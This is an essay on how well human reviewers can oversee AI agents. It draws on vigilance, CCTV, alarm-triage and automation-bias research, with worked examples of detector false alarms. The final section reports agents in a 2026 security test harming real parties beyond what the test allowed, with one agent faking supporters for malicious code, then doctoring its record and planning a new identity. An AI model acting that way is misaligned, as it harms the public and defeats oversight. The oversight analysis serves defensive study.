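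Experience may also keep people from missing more targets as a watch goes on. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people for several hundred trials, until they could detect certain targets automatically and with little effort. Detection of those targets then stayed stable throughout the watch. But this kind of skill develops when the target always looks the same. Thefts differ from one another, and so do the harmful actions an AI agent might take, so experience probably helps operators and reviewers less.

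The problem was first noticed in real work, when airmen were looking for submarines. It also appeared in a fairly realistic test of sentry duty by Johnson and McMenemy (1989). Soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours and fired a simulated rifle when they saw the silhouette of an enemy soldier pop up. Over time, they became slower to detect the targets, and their mood went from vigour to fatigue. Johnson and McMenemy recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

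Real work can also be harder than a laboratory test because people do it when they are tired. In a simulated radar task, the detection rate fell from 100 per cent after six hours awake to 70 per cent after 66 hours. The effects of lost sleep are worst in the early morning, when control rooms that run around the clock still need staff.

The objection is reasonable about the size of the decline. Nobody can apply a figure from Mackworth's clock to a town-centre operator in the third hour of a shift. But detection can still be poor even if the decline is small. The people who watched Adams's complex displays for hours barely got worse, yet they missed many signals throughout.

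### Experiments with camera pictures

Few experiments have used the kind of video that operators watch. Parasuraman and colleagues showed people videos of someone reaching for an object, which might be a knife or a hairdryer, and asked them to report the rare threatening actions. Schreibers and colleagues report that detection fell over time and that participants rated the work as increasingly demanding. This extends the vigilance decrement to video of human behaviour, although participants looked for only one kind of action and real operators look for many.

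Tickner and Poulton's prison experiment concerns the number of pictures more than how long people watched them. Schreibers and colleagues cite Wood and Clarke on the effect of watching time. Wood and Clarke studied people checking level crossings by camera and found that they were more likely to keep detection high if the whole inspection took less than five minutes.

People are poor at noticing that a stationary object has appeared or changed, especially if the change happens during a blink, a flicker or another interruption to what they see. This makes an abandoned bag hard to spot, and it has little to do with how long the operator has been watching. Switching cameras also interrupts the view, so an operator who returns to a camera may not notice what has changed there. People underestimate how prone they are to this, even when they know which conditions cause these misses.

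Trained operators do have some advantages. Researchers at Nottingham Trent, Bristol and Leeds universities recorded operators' eye movements while they rated how suspicious a scene looked. SEN.news reports in *Study: Trained CCTV Operators Delay Decisions For Accuracy* that the operators anticipated trouble very quickly but waited about two seconds before giving a judgement, which made their decisions more accurate and limited false alarms. Waiting is sensible when watching a street, where two more seconds of behaviour can reveal a lot, but an AI agent may complete its action before a live watcher has waited that long.

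Researchers have studied searching recordings even less than live watching. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) found so little research on it that *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process* relies heavily on studies of other inspection tasks. Searching recordings can take hours, or hundreds of hours after a serious crime such as a terrorist attack. Knowing that something happened should make reviewers more willing to keep looking, but it also leads them to expect to find certain things, and they do worse if those expectations are wrong.

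### Where the 20-minute claim comes from

Security companies often claim that camera operators lose concentration after about 20 minutes, a figure that has more than one origin. SecuriGroup's *Understanding The Challenges of CCTV Monitoring* recommends shifts of around that length for tasks that need intense attention.

American security guidance has long repeated the strong claim that after 20 minutes of watching monitors, most people's attention is well below an acceptable level. The claim goes back to tests that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, ran for the Department of Energy in the late 1970s. The guidance gives no detection rates or number of participants, so readers can't use it to check the claim. A later version of the guidance changed the time to between 30 and 60 minutes and cited published experiments, including Mackworth's.

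In Britain, Wood and Clarke wrote that operators stay more attentive if they work in 20-minute blocks with five-minute rests. Schreibers and colleagues repeat this but describe the evidence on breaks as limited. Wood and Clarke also mention sources that allow up to three hours of continuous general surveillance. Limits therefore range from five minutes at a level crossing to three hours for general surveillance, which suggests that no single limit suits every camera task.

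Research on vigilance gives the 20-minute figure some support. A review by Teichner (1974), cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, found that the decline in detection is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. On this evidence, detection stops getting much worse at around 20 minutes, rather than suddenly failing then. Mackworth's watchers lost about 10 per cent in half an hour, so they kept most of their ability.

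Attention therefore does decline early, as claimed, but it would be wrong to conclude that operators see almost nothing afterwards. Rotating staff every 20 minutes may prevent some of the decline, but it won't prevent the misses that fresh watchers make.

### Rare targets

Many of those remaining misses happen because real problems are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in crowded pictures that resembled baggage X-rays, and varied only how often a picture contained one.

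| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People searched less thoroughly when tools were rare. They learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and gave it sooner.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suggested a less worrying cause, that people often saw the rare target but pressed "no" out of habit. When people could correct their last answer, many of the misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with more realistic baggage pictures and found that people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. Habitual button-pressing therefore explains some of the effect in simple tasks, but not all of it in difficult ones.

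The rest seems to come mainly from people's decisions about how much evidence they need before calling an object a target and how long to search before giving up. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that when targets are rare, people require more evidence and stop searching sooner. An earlier baggage study by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people were still about as good at telling weapons from harmless objects when weapons were rare.

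Becoming stricter is partly rational. Let p be the base rate, and let the likelihood ratio be how many times more probable the evidence is if the item is a real problem than if it is harmless. A person who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should report an item when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half the items are problems and 99 when only 1 per cent are, so a reviewer should want much stronger evidence when problems are rare. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1 per cent falls back to 1. Missing a bomb is far worse than opening a suitcase for no reason, so a baggage screener should not raise their threshold very far just because bombs are rare. The experiments suggest that people respond strongly to how often targets appear, whatever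 the consequences of a miss.

The 2007 study tested several ways of getting people to adopt a better criterion, and most failed. People did adopt one after a short burst of pictures in which targets were common and they learned after each answer whether they were right. They kept it when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. In the 1960s, vigilance researchers had similarly found that people who trained with frequent signals did better in later sessions, whether those sessions had frequent or rare signals.

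Wolfe and colleagues (2013) repeated the test with 125 newly trained airport screeners. The screeners searched simulated bags, at most 5 per cent of which contained a threat, then a set with feedback in which half did, and then another set with few threats. They found a larger share of the threats when threats were common, and did better in the last set than in the earlier sets with few threats. Their additional practice by then could explain some of the gain.

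The effect also appears among experienced staff doing their normal jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 X-ray cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, a form of seeded test. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists reviewed the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. This is stronger evidence about real work than most research on the vigilance decrement, because the radiologists did not know which cases were part of the test.

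### From watching to reading

Pikaar (2015), in *Human Factors Guidelines for the design of CCTV-systems*, separates camera tasks that start with a trigger from those that do not. Without a trigger, an operator scans the pictures until something unusual happens. With a trigger, such as an alarm or a telephone call, the operator goes straight to checking. The vigilance decrement mainly affects tasks without a trigger. The low-prevalence effect can occur in both, because an operator who answers a hundred alarms without finding anything also learns to expect nothing.

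Most oversight of AI agents involves reading. A developer who follows an agent's commands as they scroll past is watching much like a camera operator, and the experiment with animal names shows that detection can decline with words as well as pictures. A developer who approves commands or reads finished code can go at their own pace and reread the text, so a moment of inattention need not cause a miss. They can still decide too quickly that there is nothing to find.

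Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested whether people miss rare attacks when reading email. Participants handled 300 messages in a simulated office job, and 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the messages contained an attack. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Each person saw only about three attacks at that rate, and an email attack differs from a harmful command buried in a long log. Still, participants read messages and acted on them one at a time, which is closer to reviewing an agent's actions than watching a pointer or searching a suitcase is.

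## What false alarms do to the person sorting alerts

A team that cannot read everything its agents do can have software read it all and pass on only the actions that look suspicious. The reviewer's job is then alert triage, sorting automatic warnings into those to pursue and those to dismiss. With alerts, the reviewer knows where to look, whereas camera operators mostly have to guess. But nearly everything in the queue may be harmless.

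### From a score to a closed alert

Triage starts with a detector, a program that examines every event and scores how suspicious it looks. Someone chooses a threshold, and every event that scores above it joins a queue as an alert. A reviewer reads the action and what led up to it, then closes the alert if they judge it harmless or escalates it to someone who can act.

A harmful action can get past this process if it scores below the threshold and triggers no alert, if its alert sits unopened in the queue, or if the reviewer opens the alert and wrongly dismisses it.

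The alarm threshold works like a human watcher's criterion. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety systems usually set the threshold very low to miss as few critical events as possible. The system then reacts to the slightest deviation from normal, and most of its alarms are false.

### How few alerts are real

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Suppose a detector with a hit rate of H and a false alarm rate of F examines N events with a base rate of p. It flags NpH harmful events and N(1 − p)F harmless ones. Dividing the real alerts by all alerts, and cancelling N, gives

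PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

In a hypothetical example, a team's agents perform 50,000 actions a day, five of them harmful. The team's detector catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4 | 1,500 | 1,504 |
| No alert | 1 | 48,495 | 48,496 |
| Total | 5 | 49,995 | 50,000 |

Only 4 of the day's 1,504 alerts are real, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.27 per cent, so a reviewer would open 376 alerts on average for each real one. At two minutes an alert, clearing the day's queue would take 50 hours.

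This is a fairly good detector, with a d′ of about 2.7, and an alert multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by about 27. But those odds start at 1 to 9,999. The same detector would have a PPV of 21 per cent if 1 per cent of actions were harmful, and 96 per cent if half of them were. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV.

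Raising the threshold shortens the queue but misses more real problems. If the scores for harmful and harmless actions follow normal curves of equal width, raising it until one alert in ten is real would give the team about ten alerts a day, but they would catch one harmful action a day instead of four. A better detector helps more. The two-stage filter that Anthropic tested on Claude Code, which had a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent and missed 17 per cent of harmful actions, would give this team about 200 alerts a day, but only four would be real, a PPV of 2 per cent.

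### Ignoring alarms, answering late and matching

People who hear many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In Getty and colleagues' experiment, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of warnings were real, but were clearly slower when only 25 per cent were.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested 138 students on a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' accuracy, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. The other 10 per cent answered nearly all or nearly none.

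Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell real alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are real and a person answers a random quarter, they make the right decision 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), compared with 75 per cent if they ignored every alarm. They also miss three-quarters of the real alarms.

Ignoring every alarm maximises correct decisions, but the best choice also depends on what each error costs, as it does in a search for rare targets. In terms of PPV, a person should respond if

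PPV / (1 − PPV) > cost of answering a false alarm / cost of ignoring a real one.

In the worked case, the left side is 1/375, so opening every alert is worthwhile if missing a harmful action is more than 375 times as bad as opening a harmless alert. This is easily true for a deleted customer database but probably not for a badly named file. A reviewer who skips alerts may therefore be responding sensibly to a detector that treats both alike.

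*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of PPVs. Fifty-six students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The system flagged 80 per cent of bad containers and 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers varied only the proportion of bad containers, which gave different groups PPVs from 10 to 90 per cent. Students earned points for correct decisions and lost the same number for wrong ones.

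The students answered almost every alarm when 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were real. When only 10 per cent were real, they answered about 16 per cent of alarms in the second half of the session. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered every one. A team whose reviewers answer half the alerts on average may therefore include some who answer nearly all of them and others who answer almost none.

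### When people can check

Students in that experiment had only the alarm to judge by. Manzey and colleagues then let 80 new students check any container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds and was always accurate, but the students couldn't do their arithmetic during it.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90 per cent of alarms were false, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98 per cent of the time. When 90 per cent of alarms were true, students were right only 87 per cent of the time, because they often acted without checking. Checking left less time for the other task. In the groups where at least half the alarms were false, students completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

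In a third experiment, checking an alarm took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. Ignoring alarms became more common in a fourth experiment, when the researchers added another task. Being busy seems to have mattered more than how long a check took.

Reviewers of AI agents are closer to the students who could check, because they can read the agent's log, which is a good reason to show the relevant part of the log beside each alert. But a real check may take minutes and be inconclusive, and the lowest PPV in the experiments was nearly 40 times that of the worked case. Reviewers with 1,504 alerts a day are also as busy as anyone in the fourth experiment, and after hundreds of false alerts, the low-prevalence effect may make them search less thoroughly when they do open an alert.

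Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. As the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) rose, people more often followed alarms without checking them, and checked them less often. The two trend lines crossed at a PPV of about 70 per cent, although only three of the studies supplied data on checking alarms.

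### The 70 per cent threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) found a similar figure in a much-cited analysis of how unreliable an automated aid can be before people do better without it. They pooled 35 results that compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. On average, the aid improved performance when it was right more than about 70 per cent of the time and made performance worse when it was right less often. Reliability explained 41 per cent of the variation in the results.

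The US Federal Aviation Administration later had researchers repeat the analysis more rigorously, to help decide whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) used 12 studies and put the crossover at 65 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, so an aid that is wrong more often than right might still help. The researchers found no reliable link between an aid's PPV and how much it helped.

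Reliability in these analyses means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including harmless events it correctly ignores. The figure is therefore almost useless for rare problems. The detector in the worked case is 97 per cent reliable, although 1,500 of its 1,504 alerts are false. A program that never raised an alert would be 99.99 per cent reliable. Rein and colleagues found that the aircraft tool easily passed the threshold when they counted every time it correctly raised no alert, but fell below the lower end of the confidence interval when they counted none of them.

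Later experiments suggest that the kind of aid and the kind of error matter as much as overall reliability. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes a test in which people looked for faults with help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. They were faster and more accurate when the system showed what it based its judgement on. Without this explanation, they did no better than people working alone.

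In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) played dashcam videos to licensed drivers, with beeps to warn them of hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, so there were no false alarms. When the warning system was on, it beeped between half a second before the hazard appeared and a tenth of a second after, but in 20 per cent of videos it did not beep at all. Drivers responded faster when they heard the beeps, even late ones. In the second experiment, half the videos contained no hazard and some of the beeps were false alarms. The warnings no longer helped drivers, even when the system was right 80 per cent of the time. However, drivers located over 90 per cent of hazards anyway, which left little room for improvement, and in the first experiment they knew that a hazard was coming. Comparing the two experiments therefore does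 not isolate the effect of false alarms, but the second does show that an aid with reliability above 70 per cent can fail to help.

In theory, the point at which an aid stops helping also depends on how well the person performs without it, so there may be no single threshold. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) models a person who combines their own judgement with an aid's. The pair gains most when both are about equally good at telling problems from harmless events. A person who trusts a much worse aid too much can do worse than they would alone, and a person who trusts a much better aid too little does worse than the aid would alone. People can also find it hard to stop relying on a bad aid, which Wickens and Dixon compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver" (quoted in *Transparent systems, opaque results*).

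### False alarms in air traffic control

Alarm fatigue is the gradual loss of response among people who hear false alarms throughout their working lives. Air traffic controllers are a better test of it than laboratory volunteers, because they work with an alarm system for years rather than for an hour or so.

False alarms are common in air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that controllers had no use for 62 per cent of the alerts warning that two aircraft at cruising altitude might come too close, or for 91 per cent of those warning that an aircraft was too low. Near airports, the figure for alerts that two aircraft might come too close was 44 per cent. The estimates rest partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they may count as false alarms some real alerts that controllers wrongly ignored.

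The proportion of false alarms can be much higher. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, a PPV of 0.6 per cent, close to the worked case's. But these controllers received about one alert a day, while the invented team receives 1,504.

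Yet false alarms do not always make air traffic controllers ignore real ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, of which 47 per cent were false. Controllers at sites with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones, respond late or let aircraft come too close. Controllers had often begun to respond before the alert sounded.

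That last finding probably explains the others. The controllers were already watching the aircraft, so an alert only confirmed or contradicted what they thought. Like Manzey's students, they could check it, but they could do so faster, at a glance. A reviewer who opens an alert about an AI agent has usually not been following that agent, and has to reconstruct what it was doing before they can judge the alert. The absence of a cry-wolf effect among controllers therefore offers limited reassurance about reviewers, also because many people in the laboratory still answered most alarms at a PPV of 53 per cent.

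### When silence is usually right

A detector that is usually right can also lead its reviewer to rely on it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automatic system's output, or to stop looking when the system raises no alert. A reviewer with this bias will miss whatever the detector misses.

In the worked case, the detector raises no alert on 48,496 actions a day, one of which is harmful. A reviewer who checked 100 of these at random every day would find a harmful one about every 485 days, so giving up on these checks would be understandable. But the detector misses one harmful action in five, and a reviewer who reads only alerts can't catch those, however carefully they work.

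Manzey and colleagues found that when nine alarms in ten were false and there was no way to check, students ignored most alarms, yet the same students all trusted the green light that meant a container was fine. These errors do not cancel out. When real problems are rare, most alarms are false and most all-clears are correct, which encourages people to ignore the detector's warnings and trust its all-clears.

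The students who could check the system's green lights checked significantly more of them when 7 per cent were wrong than when 2 per cent were. But the researchers had trained them with feedback and then told them exactly how many bad containers the system missed. Reviewers seldom have such figures, and without them they have little reason to check more.

Wrong advice does more harm when it comes from a source that is usually right. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 students to judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In some sessions, an on-screen character suggested an answer. One character was right 82 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. Students were clearly less accurate when the more reliable character was wrong than when it was right. Whether the less reliable character was right or wrong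 made no clear difference to their accuracy, so they had apparently learned to disregard its suggestions, although these still slowed them down.

Zhang and colleagues excluded four students from this analysis for getting more than half of the difficult shapes wrong when the better character misled them. The researchers took these errors as a sign of inattention, but the four may equally have been the students with the strongest automation bias, in which case the published result understates that bias. When they mixed the characters at random in a second experiment, wrong suggestions still reduced accuracy on difficult shapes, but the better character no longer misled students noticeably more than the worse one.

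People also give good advice too little weight. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports on people who worked with an aid whose d′ was 3, slightly better than the detector in the worked case. Their results were close to those of the least efficient ways of combining two opinions, and pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. The same person can give good advice too little weight on average and still follow bad advice on a hard case, where they have the least evidence of their own to set against it, so automation bias is not a general tendency to trust machines too much. In both of Zhang's experiments, wrong suggestions did more damage on the difficult shapes.

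In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents makes this worse over time, because people who let a system do the work lose the skills they need to judge it. Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, and its evidence on skills comes mostly from other uses of AI. They do cite a study in which experienced developers supervising coding agents took shortcuts. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts of a program).

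When code passes a test, as when a detector raises no alarm, that is good evidence that the faults the test's author thought of are absent, but it is not evidence about other faults. The EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias, but Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether anyone can realistically do this at every decision. For a developer with dozens of passing changes to approve, staying alert would mean rereading code that is nearly always fine.

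## From noticing a problem to stopping it

A reviewer who opens the right alert and recognises a harmful action still has to get it stopped. Some reviewers can refuse a request or end the agent's run themselves. Others have to escalate the problem to someone with the authority to act. Camera operators nearly always have to escalate, but researchers who sat beside them found that they often told nobody about the problems they noticed.

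### How often operators tell anyone

Researchers working with Gill and Spriggs spent 462 hours observing the 13 British control rooms. Operators told someone outside the room about roughly a fifth of the incidents they monitored. Only a third of the incidents involved an identifiable offence, so leaving many of them unreported did no harm. But operators reported only a quarter of the crime-related incidents to the police.

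Some of the incidents they kept to themselves look serious. The observers noted someone trying to break into a metal shed, a possible theft from a shop and a "man wielding knife in bar".

The figure of a quarter probably makes operators look more passive than they were, because the police or shop staff had told them about 26 per cent of all incidents. If the share was the same for crime-related incidents, and operators had no need to report any of those back, they reported about a third of the crime-related incidents they found themselves. Operators in two rooms reported nothing during the observations, but neither room existed mainly to send police to live incidents. One covered car parks and supplied recordings to investigators, and the other was there to reassure the public.

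Norris and Armstrong measured a later stage, whether police came. In the three control rooms they studied, there were 45 deployments and 12 arrests, or one deployment every 13 hours and one arrest every 49 hours. Police went to about 5 per cent of the people or groups that operators chose to watch.

A low deployment rate can be good if the operators' suspicions were weak. The civil liberties group Statewatch reviewed Norris and Armstrong's book about the same rooms. Its review, *UK: CCTV in practice*, reports that over half of the deployments began with suspicion about what somebody was doing, although only 24 per cent of the people watched had been picked out for their behaviour. Black people accounted for 32 per cent of those watched, but only 14 per cent of deployments and one of the 12 arrests. Many of the operators' weakest suspicions therefore did not lead to a deployment.

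The number of arrests is also an imprecise measure of crimes stopped. Statewatch notes that the arrests for breach of the peace resulted only from the police approaching people, so in those cases the intervention seems to have caused the offence.

### Why operators keep quiet

Reporting an incident was often slow and unpleasant. Operators who rang 999, the public emergency number, waited behind other callers. One operator told Gill and Spriggs, "I had someone being beaten up for half an hour" while he tried to get through to the police dispatchers, and he eventually rang 999.

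Police staff sometimes reprimanded operators for using the direct line and told them to ring 999 instead, which made the operators reluctant to call at all. Operators also resented having to justify what they had seen. One complained of being questioned closely about drug deals that, he said, every operator in the room knew how to spot.

In three rooms, operators could send a picture to the police control room and often did so without telephoning. The police then had to notice the picture and work out why it mattered, so the operator had only passed the job of watching to them. In one of these rooms, the link showed whatever was on the operator's main monitor, so the picture changed whenever the operator switched cameras, which annoyed the police.

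Communication was better in the three rooms where police officers worked some of the shifts. Of the 92 calls that police made to the 13 rooms, 44 came while an officer was present. In one city, an officer in the room with a police radio helped increase the number of public order offences reported.

Operators also learn from what happened to their earlier reports. In Newark, they stopped reporting some incidents because police cars arrived too late. Piza and colleagues cite two similar cases. Operators in Oslo stopped reporting street drug deals because police there were focusing on traffickers. In the other case, an operator watched a shoplifter and told nobody because he believed too few staff were on duty to respond quickly.

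This can be a reasonable decision. Let q be the operator's confidence that an incident is real, r the chance that help arrives in time, B the value of stopping the incident, and k the cost of reporting it, including the wait on the telephone and the risk of a reprimand. Reporting is worthwhile if qrB > k, or

q > k / (rB).

Suppose the burden of reporting an incident is a tenth of the benefit of stopping it. An operator who is sure of a prompt response should report anything at least 10 per cent likely to be real. If help arrives in time only one time in five, the operator should wait until they are at least 50 per cent sure. If it arrives in time less than one time in ten, reporting is not worthwhile even when they are certain. Slow responses raise the operator's criterion for reporting, just as rare targets do, and an observer in the room could easily mistake the resulting drop in reports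 for inattention.

The rule leaves out how reports affect future responses. A manager who receives few reports may conclude that there is little to respond to and see no reason to speed up the response. The rule also does not easily explain the case of the man with the knife, since the value of stopping him was high. The observers' notes are very brief, though, and somebody in the bar may already have called the police.

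An approval gate avoids most of this, because a developer can stop an agent's command by refusing it, without having to persuade anyone else. A reviewer who reads logs afterwards and reports concerns to a busy security team is in much the same position as a camera operator, and will likewise learn whether reporting is worth the effort.

### The Newark trial

In the summer of 2011, Piza and colleagues and the Newark police tested giving operators fewer cameras to watch and officers waiting to respond. The researchers grouped cameras with overlapping or neighbouring views into schemes. They chose 38 schemes containing 64 cameras, in an area small enough for two patrol cars to cover. They matched the schemes into 19 pairs with similar levels of violence, disorder and drug activity, then randomly assigned one scheme in each pair to the new arrangement.

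An extra operator watched only the chosen schemes, from 8 pm to midnight, Wednesday to Saturday, for 11 weeks. If the 64 cameras were split about evenly between the chosen and comparison schemes, the operator watched just over 30 cameras instead of the usual 73. The operator bypassed the dispatch queue by radioing a supervisor who was out with two patrol cars, whose officers had no other calls to answer. The cars were unmarked and patrolled the whole area, including the comparison schemes, so that more visible policing alone would not explain any effect. Officers were to act only on the operator's reports, unless they came across an emergency or a crime in progress.

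The usual two operators watched all the other cameras and could not open the chosen ones during those hours. They had fewer cameras to watch than normal, under 60 each, so they may have given the comparison schemes slightly more attention than usual. This would make the new arrangement look a little less effective than it was.

The extra operators reported 74 incidents, compared with four in the same places over the same weeks of the previous year. They averaged nearly seven a week from at most 16 hours of watching. In the year before the trial, the entire 146-camera system ran around the clock and averaged 1.5 a week.

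Police acted on 64 of the 74 reports, or 86 per cent (the article misprints this as 56.5). Thirty-nine of the actions were arrests. In the other 25, officers stopped people to question them or check for outstanding warrants. Across the whole system in the previous year, police had acted on about 47 per cent of reports.

To see whether crime fell, the researchers counted calls to the police about places in view of the cameras and compared them with the same period in 2010. The last column of the table shows the estimated change relative to the comparison schemes, adjusted for earlier calls and the size of the area.

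| Calls about | Chosen schemes, 2010 to 2011 | Comparison schemes, 2010 to 2011 | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, trial hours | 40 to 25 | 21 to 34 | −48% (significant) |
| Violence, whole trial days | 107 to 74 | 72 to 84 | −40% (significant) |
| Violence, all 11 weeks | 186 to 130 | 130 to 123 | −22% |
| Disorder, trial hours | 40 to 45 | 22 to 48 | −49% (significant) |
| Disorder, whole trial days | 151 to 140 | 100 to 115 | −33% |
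| Disorder, all 11 weeks | 273 to 210 | 183 to 195 | −41% (significant) |

Calls about drugs did not fall significantly in any of the three periods, even though 55 of the operators' 74 reports concerned drugs. Piza and colleagues suggest that arresting dealers may have prevented violence and disorder around drug markets without disrupting the markets. If they are right, the largest effects were on problems that made up a minority of the reports.

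The estimates are also very uncertain. With 19 schemes in each group, the trial had about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 70 per cent chance of detecting a large one, while researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. The team therefore accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false positive in each test instead of the usual 5 per cent, although all four significant results met or came close to the 5 per cent standard. In a trial this small, only effects that look large reach significance, so significant estimates tend to be too high.

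During the trial hours, calls about violence fell by 15 in the chosen schemes and rose by 13 in the comparison schemes, so the total hardly changed. This calls for some caution, because the same pattern would appear if violence the year before had happened to be unusually high in the chosen schemes and unusually low in the comparison schemes. Adjusting for earlier calls should remove much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it in so small a trial.

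Disorder seems to have moved into surrounding streets during the trial hours, but over the full 11 weeks it fell there too. In the 11 weeks after the trial ended, the chosen schemes no longer had significantly less violence or disorder than the others.

The rise in reports is much harder to attribute to chance, but the trial cannot show what caused it. The extra operators had fewer cameras to watch, so they were more likely to see each incident. The waiting cars made each sighting more worth reporting. The extra operators were also new to the job, whereas the regular staff had worked in the unit for a long time, and Piza and colleagues acknowledge that the newcomers may have been more alert.

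To separate the first two causes, a trial would need four groups of cameras: one with an extra operator, one with dedicated cars, one with both and one with neither. The same staff would have to rotate through all four groups so that novelty did not favour any of them.

The type of incident weakly suggests that police response influenced reporting. Three-quarters of the reports concerned drugs, which operators in Oslo stopped reporting when police lost interest. The regular Newark operators may have seen many drug deals but thought them not worth adding to the queue. In the chosen schemes, police had acted on all four of the previous year's reports, as one would expect if operators reported incidents only when they were confident of a response, but four reports are far too few to confirm this.

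A police force may not need to reserve cars to get the same benefit. In Baltimore, operators alerted narcotics and bicycle officers directly because these officers did not have to answer ordinary calls and could go immediately.

### Cameras that somebody watches

Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, combined 76 studies that compared places with and without cameras. Crime fell by about 15 per cent where staff actively monitored the cameras, but there was no significant effect where nobody did.

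This fits the idea that cameras work better when someone can respond to what they show. However, nobody randomly assigned towns to monitor their cameras or only record. A town that pays for operators may also have better lighting, have more police or be more committed to the scheme. A significant effect in one group of studies but not in another also does not prove that the two groups differ, especially if the second is smaller or its results vary more.

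Crime can also fall without an operator intervening, because people who expect to be caught may not attempt it. That expectation seems to depend on whether police respond. Piza and colleagues cite interviews with prisoners, most of whom did not regard cameras as a serious threat and worried more about whether police would come. Those whom cameras had previously helped to catch or convict took them more seriously.

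The threat of being recorded can sometimes be enough to deter offenders. Hawkeye, a system aimed at vehicle crime, had the largest effect of the systems Gill and Spriggs evaluated, although its operators had too many cameras to watch closely and communicated poorly with the police. Its cameras covered nearly the whole area, and police regularly used the recordings to investigate thefts. A similar shortage of operators did more harm to a town-centre system, because it was meant to deal with drunken disorder and needed somebody to spot trouble and send officers while it was happening.

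A car thief may stay away from a car park because police used its recordings to convict a friend. Reading an AI agent's logs afterwards may not deter the agent in the same way. A developer who finds a harmful action in a log can correct the agent's instructions, retrain its model or withdraw it, but this helps only with later runs.

### The maintainer who refused

Camera operators often cannot stop an event they see. In two incidents in July 2026, organisations running AI agents could have stopped them but did not notice in time what the agents were doing.

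The first organisation was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models, to measure how well agents could complete it. They wanted to find the limits of what the models could do, so they gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. Products on sale do not run under these conditions.

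In 10 of the runs, agents took actions that the test did not permit against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source software project and invented several people to press for it. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, caught the malicious code and refused to approve it.

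This was an approval gate, and it worked. The maintainer saw the actual change before it took effect and could block it without asking anyone. But the maintainer had no power over the agent, which kept running. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. In another case, a member of the public suspected that an agent's code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. That person could protect their own computer but, like the maintainer, could not stop the agent.

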